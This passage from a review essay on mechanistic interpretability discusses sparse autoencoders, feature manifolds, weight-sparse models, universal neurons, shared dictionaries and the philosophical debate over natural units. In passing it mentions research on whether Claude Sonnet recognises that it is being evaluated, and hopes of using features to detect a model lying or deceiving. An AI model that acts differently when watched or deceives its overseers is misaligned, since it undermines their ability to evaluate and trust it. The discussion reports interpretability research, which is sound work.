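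Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much weight to give these figures. They suggest that a network may have many equally good, faithful decompositions. Their own decomposition is also incomplete. When the method removes unnecessary pieces at random, what remains predicts text about as well as the original model did after 27% of its training. The decomposition withstands a 20-step search for damaging combinations of removals, but a 160-step search changes the output drastically.

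### Features that lie on curves

A single direction may be the wrong kind of unit for quantities that a network represents as a circle or another curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* tests this with SAEs trained on points from a plain circle. Two numbers are enough to describe such a point, but the loss kept falling as the SAEs gained latents, and levelled off only after dozens. Each latent covered a short arc. An SAE trained on a language model might therefore use its extra latents to divide common curves more finely instead of finding rarer features.

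*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found the same kind of tiling when it compared curves in real activations with their SAE reconstructions. Each latent covered only a small section of a curve, and the shape was visible only in the whole group of latents. SAE designs also differed in how they divided the space around a curve.

This affects what counts as finding the same part again. Two SAEs could each place six latents around the same circle, with the second set rotated 30 degrees from the first. No latent in one SAE would match a latent in the other, though both would have found the circle. Comparing the planes spanned by each group would show that the SAEs agree, but the researcher would first have to work out which latents belong together.

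### Networks with few weights

Researchers can also train a network so that its parts are easier to separate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Across several simple tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit's units from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

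*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights. In sparse models trained on code and on simple stories, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed the researchers' two checks for whether a weight has an understandable role. This was not true of ordinary models, including Pythia-70M.

This result, together with Bricken and colleagues' failure to get clean neurons from sparse activations, suggests that sparse connections matter more than sparse firing. The best kind of unit may also differ between networks, since how a network is trained affects how cleanly its neurons separate. The sparse models don't show what the units of an ordinary model are, but the 2025 study also trained sparse models together with linear maps to and from an existing ordinary model, which may allow researchers to compare the two.

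### Units that recur in other networks

A unit that appears in several separately trained networks is less likely to be an accident of one network. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) looked for universal neurons, meaning neurons whose activations were highly correlated across five GPT-2 models trained from scratch. These neurons appeared early in training and became more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of those found at one stage of training were still universal at later stages, and removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

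The 80% figure describes how long universal neurons last, not what share of neurons are universal. Brown and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers suggests that most neurons have no close match in another network, so universal neurons may be a reliable minority.

Retraining on a new task also changes many neurons. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an object-recognition AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer kept the same best-matching concept. Some of the others switched to a visually similar concept. Two dog detectors came to detect horses and cows, which are common in pictures of pastures.

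When separately trained dictionaries differ between models, the cause may be the models themselves or the instability of SAEs. Several groups avoid this ambiguity by training one dictionary for several models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does this for three image models with different training goals. At each training step, the method encodes one model's activations as a list of latent strengths, then uses that list to reconstruct the activations of all three. The resulting latents represented things ranging from colours to whole objects. Latents that were shared more widely among the three models tended to be more important to their outputs. This is some of the most direct evidence that parts with large effects are also the ones that recur, though one model, DINOv2, also had features of its own.

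In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built one dictionary for four small language models from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models tokenize text differently, so the method compares them only at points where all four have processed exactly the same text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. During training, the four models jointly determine which 128 latents activate, but half the time a single model determines them, which prepares the dictionary for use with one model.

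The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately on each model. When latents were selected independently for each of the four models on the same text, an average of 59 of the 128 were the same in all four. A typical latent's strengths correlated at about 0.79 between models, 1.8 times the correlation for latents matched between separate SAEs.

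Some of this agreement comes from the training goal, which rewards latents that help reconstruct every model. Ognev and colleagues therefore looked at properties they hadn't trained for. Descriptions that clearly fitted a latent in one model usually fitted it in the others, but only 17% of latents had a single shared description clear enough to test. Agreement about what the latents do was weaker. Scores for how closely each latent was tied to the model's input and to its output had correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48 between models. Two models may therefore share a latent that responds to the same text but use it differently.

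New models could be added without changing the dictionary. The researchers froze it and trained only an encoder and decoder for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company. The frozen dictionary reconstructed Hunyuan's activations as well as an SAE trained specifically for that model.

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected five language models through a shared space that isn't divided into latents. Probes trained on four models worked almost as well on the fifth, with an average detection score of 0.959 compared with 0.966, where 0.5 is chance. But the researchers first screened candidate models by testing whether a linear map could match their activations to Llama's. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and the researchers kept only the high scorers, so the result doesn't apply to language models in general.

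A shared space is also weaker evidence of reusable features than shared units are. If one model's activations were an exact rotation of another's, a linear map would align the two spaces perfectly, even if no neuron in one matched a neuron in the other. Kim and colleagues also trained a single SAE on the shared space, but this doesn't show that the models learned the same units, because the SAE's latents are shared by design.

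## The argument over natural units

Experiments can show that people find SAE latents easier to describe than neurons, or compare how many of each a circuit needs. These results don't settle whether any of these units is natural, meaning that it reflects the network's own organisation and not only the analyst's method or question. Researchers disagree about whether networks have natural units, and some doubt that the question matters.

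Part of the dispute is about what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a feature: a neuron, a direction, an entry in an SAE's dictionary and a node in a circuit. It attributes the ambiguity to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends the distinction that philosophers make between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal item that carries the information, such as a direction, and the content is what the information is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The argument over natural units is mostly about vehicles. Two researchers can agree that a model represents weekdays but disagree about whether the vehicle is a circle, seven latents or a group of neurons.

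### Features as variables in a program

Chris Olah, first author of *Zoom In*, compares a neural network to a compiled computer program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022). In this analogy, the weights are the program's instructions and the activations are its memory. Someone who reverse-engineers a program has no variable names, so they have to work out which stretches of memory hold a single variable and what each variable means. An instruction such as y = x + 5 is meaningless without knowing what x and y stand for. Likewise, nobody can understand a weight without knowing what the activations it connects represent.

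Olah's main argument is that a network has too many possible states to understand one at a time. If a layer keeps track of 30 properties, each either present or absent, it can be in about a billion different states, but a researcher has only 30 properties to understand. Programmers can follow large programs because they can think about the variables separately. Understanding a network would therefore require breaking its activations into parts that make sense separately. A network might not have such parts, and Olah presents their existence as an assumption.

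Some researchers define a feature as any function of the input. Olah objects that any mixture of features would then be a feature too, and wants a definition that separates a car detector from a "car and cat detector". One proposal defines features as the "independent units" that a representation decomposes into. Another defines them as the things a network would devote a neuron to if it had enough neurons. Neither definition requires that people can understand the feature.

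Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend realism about features with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. According to this argument, theories about electrons predict new results so well that their success would be a miracle if nothing like electrons existed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason similarly that a network that predicts new data well has probably captured real structure in the data. They also argue that a researcher's explanation probably resembles the network's actual computation if it predicts the activations at every layer and interventions have the effects it implies. They conclude that we should be realists about features "as variables of computation", and that each network has a unique correct explanation.

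They also adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent. The last condition means that patching the activations into another run can make the network treat an input as having a property it lacks. Judging by Feucht and colleagues' probes, ablations and patches, the sums that Llama computes for date questions come close to meeting all three conditions.

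The claim of uniqueness is harder to defend. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) themselves open *Evaluating Explanations* with two published explanations of the same small network, which both seemed valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. Good predictions also don't guarantee matching internal variables, because a network could capture real structure in its data without storing that structure in separable units.

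### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that networks represent many things as directions but doubts that a list of directions could describe everything a network does. Smith calls the opposing view the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that all of a network's representations are directions and that each direction has one meaning, which people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If both claims were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe what the network does.

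Some plans for AI safety depend on finding a complete set of features. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggests that such a set might one day help researchers establish that a model will never lie, because they could check each feature in turn. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative. It would fail if a model could lie using something not in the set. Smith points out that a researcher who only wants to find examples of worrying behaviour doesn't need a complete set.

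Smith disputes the claim that each direction has one understandable meaning with the example of a loop counter, the variable a program uses to track how many times it has repeated a step. The program needs the counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it would struggle to name it. Smith also found latents in small Pythia models that one circuit used to determine whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these latents seemed to mean something narrower, judging by the texts that activated them most. Smith concludes that a latent's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which can vary.

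Smith disputes the claim that everything is a direction, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can follow a rule without storing a statement of it. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many continuations favoured it. Some variable records the choice, but the reason lies in the search as a whole, and perhaps no single part of the system represents it.

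The loop counter is an independent unit, so it isn't a problem for Olah's definition, but it is one for anyone who hopes to understand a network from a list of labels. The chess example is a more serious problem for realists, though less so in the case of language models. AlphaZero runs its search as a separate procedure around its network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. It is an open empirical question how much of a language model's behaviour has no explicit representation behind it. Researchers can't answer it from the features they have already found because, as Ronge and colleagues point out, the fact that some features are interpretable doesn't imply that most are.

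### Choosing the unit to suit the task

Williams and colleagues object to the search for the "One True Decomposition" of a neural network. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, write of "carving neural networks at their joints". When a larger SAE splits one latent into several, researchers who expect a single correct list of features see a failure of the method. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which level is correct. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they would accept one decomposition for controlling a model's outputs and another for detecting deception.

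*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) also ties the choice of unit to the goals of a study, and calls for standard evaluations to compare different kinds of units. Barez and colleagues define a feature by what researchers can do with it, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They add that the same concept may have many such structures, because a model may represent refusal, for instance, across several layers and components.

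Even realists accept part of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that we can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. An engineer who must guarantee that a critical system is safe needs a finer explanation than one who wants to steer a chatbot's tone. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi still hold that the network determines which explanations are faithful to it.

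The word "pragmatic" also describes a choice about what to work on. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to safety problems on which it could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being evaluated, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods. This is a reason to try steering first, but it isn't evidence that networks lack natural units, and a realist could agree with the team's priorities.

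Pragmatism doesn't explain why a unit chosen for one purpose sometimes serves another that nobody had in mind, since the analyst's goals can't account for the second use. For example, Lindsey and colleagues' addition feature also helped Claude 3.5 Haiku predict the year of a journal citation. Williams and colleagues' standard also isn't purely a matter of taste, because whether an intervention works depends on the network.

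### From memorised cases to computational primitives

Lawrence Chan, who devised the example of the cubes and eggs, thinks that "feature" covers a range of meanings. They run from a single memorised input, to a class of inputs that the network treats alike, to the primitives of the network's algorithm, which are the variables it actually computes with.

Chan defends all three uses. A model has probably just memorised celebrities' birth dates, so there is no general rule to find. If researchers can confirm that a network handles all red cubes in the same way, they can test red cubes as a class instead of testing every picture of one. They can also use new kinds of input, such as a red cylinder, to find how far along the range a proposed feature lies.

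According to Chan, researchers have definitively identified true primitives only in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, and it was difficult even there. One such network did modular addition, in which only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts. Chan and colleagues first checked every possible input and concluded that the MLP block multiplied sines and cosines together, though they couldn't say how. Chan later guessed that it used the identity

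xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

with a series of straight lines standing in for each square. A subsequent study found that the block was approximating a trigonometric integral instead. Each revision changed the account of how the block gets its result, but not what the result is. A researcher can therefore be right about what a part does while being wrong about the primitives inside it.

### Natural kinds and real patterns

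Philosophers have argued over similar questions about science in general. A natural kind, such as gold, is a category that people discover rather than invent. One sign of a natural kind is that findings about some of its members hold for the others. Every piece of pure gold has the same melting point, but the melting point of one object in a drawer can't be used to predict that of the others. By this standard, a latent is a good candidate for a natural unit if findings about it from one task hold in another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list the theory of natural kinds among several ideas suggesting that capable networks will come to learn the same concepts.

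Dennett's standard for a real pattern is less demanding. In the Game of Life, a simple computer world, each square of a grid turns on or off according to the state of its neighbours. A shape called a glider consists of five squares that are on, and it reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. No square moves, and the rules don't mention gliders. Dennett still counts the glider as a real pattern because anyone who recognises it can predict where it will be with much less work than calculating every square.

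Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that a grammatical pattern in a language model can be real without matching any single mechanism in the network. They compare grammatical structure to beliefs. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never thought about it, so there is probably no item in the brain that consistently corresponds to the belief. The belief still helps to explain what they say. Futrell and Mahowald expect that researchers will have to get used to answers that aren't a clear yes or no.

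This kind of realism is enough for a linguist who wants to know whether a model follows a rule. An engineer who wants to delete a behaviour also has to know where in the model it is produced, and a real pattern may not be in any one place.

*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) considers a third idea, structural realism, which holds that successful theories capture real structure even when later scientists change their minds about which objects exist. The paper suggests that if networks discover real patterns, networks of different designs should converge. Structural realism also fits some findings within one network. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents changed from run to run but occupied a similar subspace each time.

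### The argument from reuse

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a good explanation accounts for many observations with the same parts. They criticise research on circuits for mostly explaining one task at a time, and point to the heads that complete repeated text, which models reuse in many tasks, as an example of what to look for. They define a measure of this virtue:

co-explanation = log [P(all the observations | E) / Πᵢ P(observation i | E)]

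where E is the explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher removes a group of neurons that has a 50% chance of harming a model's sums and a 50% chance of harming its dates. If one adder serves both, the removal harms both or neither, so the chance that it harms both is 50%. With two independent adders, the chance is 25%. Using logarithms to base 2, the explanation with one adder scores log(0.5/0.25) = 1 when both are harmed, and the explanation with two scores 0.

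A preference for shared parts isn't evidence that a network has them, and it could lead researchers to report them too readily. The argument from reuse tries to supply the evidence:

1. Researchers study several behaviours of one network, starting from different questions.
2. They keep finding the same unit, and changing it affects each behaviour in the way that its proposed role predicts.
3. This agreement would be unlikely if the unit were only a product of the researchers' questions or methods.
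4. It would be unsurprising if the network itself computed with the unit.
5. Unless something else explains the agreement equally well, the unit probably belongs to the network.

This has the same form as the no-miracles argument, and its strength depends on two probabilities:

odds after the agreement = odds before × P(agreement if natural) / P(agreement if an artefact)

If a natural unit would produce the agreement 80% of the time and an artefact 10% of the time, seeing the agreement raises even odds that the feature is a natural unit to 8 to 1. If an artefact would produce it 60% of the time, the odds rise only to 4 to 3.

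Agreement can be an artefact of researchers asking similar questions. Feucht and colleagues chose to compare months, weekdays, hours and sums, which are all arithmetic. More generally, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that researchers' hopes for applications such as AI safety influence what they study and what evidence convinces them. But similar questions narrow the conclusion more than they undermine it. Llama may have a natural unit for adding, even if nobody has shown that the unit does anything else. Researchers can also start from the unit and look for unexpected uses, which is how they found the journal citation. That approach is biased towards cases in which the unit is active. Drawing the tasks at random and reporting the failures would be fairer.

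Methods can share biases too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE assumes that features are linear and rarely active. Choosing a TopK or JumpReLU design adds the assumption that a feature is seldom both weak and important. Methods that start from a concept can also share a mistake. Olah describes an image model with a detector for dog heads in one layer and separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before it. A probe for dog heads will succeed in the earlier layer by combining those detectors, although that layer may have no dog-head feature, so several probes could point to the same non-existent unit.

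Researchers can address this by comparing methods that don't share the assumption and testing predictions that none of the methods was trained to satisfy. In the dog example, they could check whether the next layer uses one combined direction or the three signals separately. Such comparisons are rare, and their results don't always support natural units. Kassem and colleagues' crosscoder latent, for instance, had little in common with the persona vectors.

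Another worry is that some recurring units are infrastructure, such as the MLP blocks that appeared in every task's circuit in Llama-3.2-3B. Engineers put whole blocks in the network, so their recurrence is weak evidence of how training organised it. But a unit can be general and still be natural, just as a heart is an organ even though it supports everything an animal does.

The important question is whether researchers know what the unit does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a unit's causal relevance, which an ablation can establish, from its causal role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird's song, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing disrupted downstream regions, which made the silenced region look more essential than it was. Ablating a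 block may disrupt later layers in a similar way, so step 2 requires effects that match a proposed role. The blocks that recur in every task don't yet meet that condition.

The last objection is that a function can recur without the same unit recurring, which makes agreement less likely even when the unit is natural. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neural activity on both sides of a motor area predicted the movement. This activity pattern soon returned after the experimenters briefly silenced one side, but when they silenced both, it did not return before the wait ended. Each side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, so one study could locate the plan on the left and another on the right, and both would be correct.

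Realists can reply that the natural unit in such cases is larger or more abstract than the one that failed to recur. Hu and colleagues cite circuits in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components changed. This reply needs a limit, because any two tasks have something in common if the description is vague enough, such as "selects the right word". Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a criterion from the physicist David Deutsch that could provide one. It says that a good explanation is hard to vary, so that small changes can't make it fit whatever happens. "Llama adds the two numbers and then converts the sum to a month" meets this criterion fairly well, because it would have counted against this explanation if patching from "six months after August" had made the model answer a plain sum with 2 instead of 14.

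### Degrees and levels

Naturalness may be a matter of degree. Chemical elements have sharp boundaries and biological species often don't, but both support predictions about new samples. Real patterns also come in degrees, since some can save more calculation than others, and so do the features on Chan's range. A unit in a network could likewise take part in more or fewer behaviours, and predictions about it could be more or less reliable.

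Being unsure where a unit's boundary lies is different from being unsure whether the unit is natural. Feucht and colleagues used their judgement to set the cut-off for Llama's 28 adding neurons, so the group's boundary is vague, but the group can still have a definite function. A realist can accept this and still say that some ways of dividing the layer are better than others.

A network could also have natural units at several levels. Olah compares most work on circuits to the study of tiny veins, and wonders whether networks also have larger structures, like a heart or a respiratory system. The evidence comes mainly from image models, whose features often form families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles. In models with layers divided into branches, similar neurons gather in the same branch, and a small experiment found a similar organisation in a model without branches.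 Olah expects language models to have such structure too, but thinks superposition hides it.

Williams and colleagues describe levels as mechanisms inside mechanisms. Someone who studies a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a single event, while someone who studies the cell treats it as the work of many ion channels. Neither description is more real than the other. Llama's adder has a similar structure, with a small group of neurons for each period inside the larger set of 28. Removing the odd–even pair only shifts the answer to a neighbouring month, while removing the whole set damages both dates and sums. A researcher who studied only one of these levels would have trouble predicting both results.

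Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of level as a hypothesis and testing it against neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to some property should check whether the remaining neurons still carry information about that property, as they often do in the brain's prefrontal cortex. After finding a pattern across a whole population, the researcher should check whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

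Levels of description are easiest to reconcile with realism when they nest. Organs consist of cells, so an anatomist and a cell biologist needn't disagree. Some descriptions of networks don't nest, like the lists of animals and attributes in Bushnaq's imagined model. If interventions based on each list succeeded, both lists would describe something real, but neither would be a more detailed version of the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect one correct explanation, so they would then have to find a single account that includes both lists. Williams and colleagues would keep both and use whichever suited the question.
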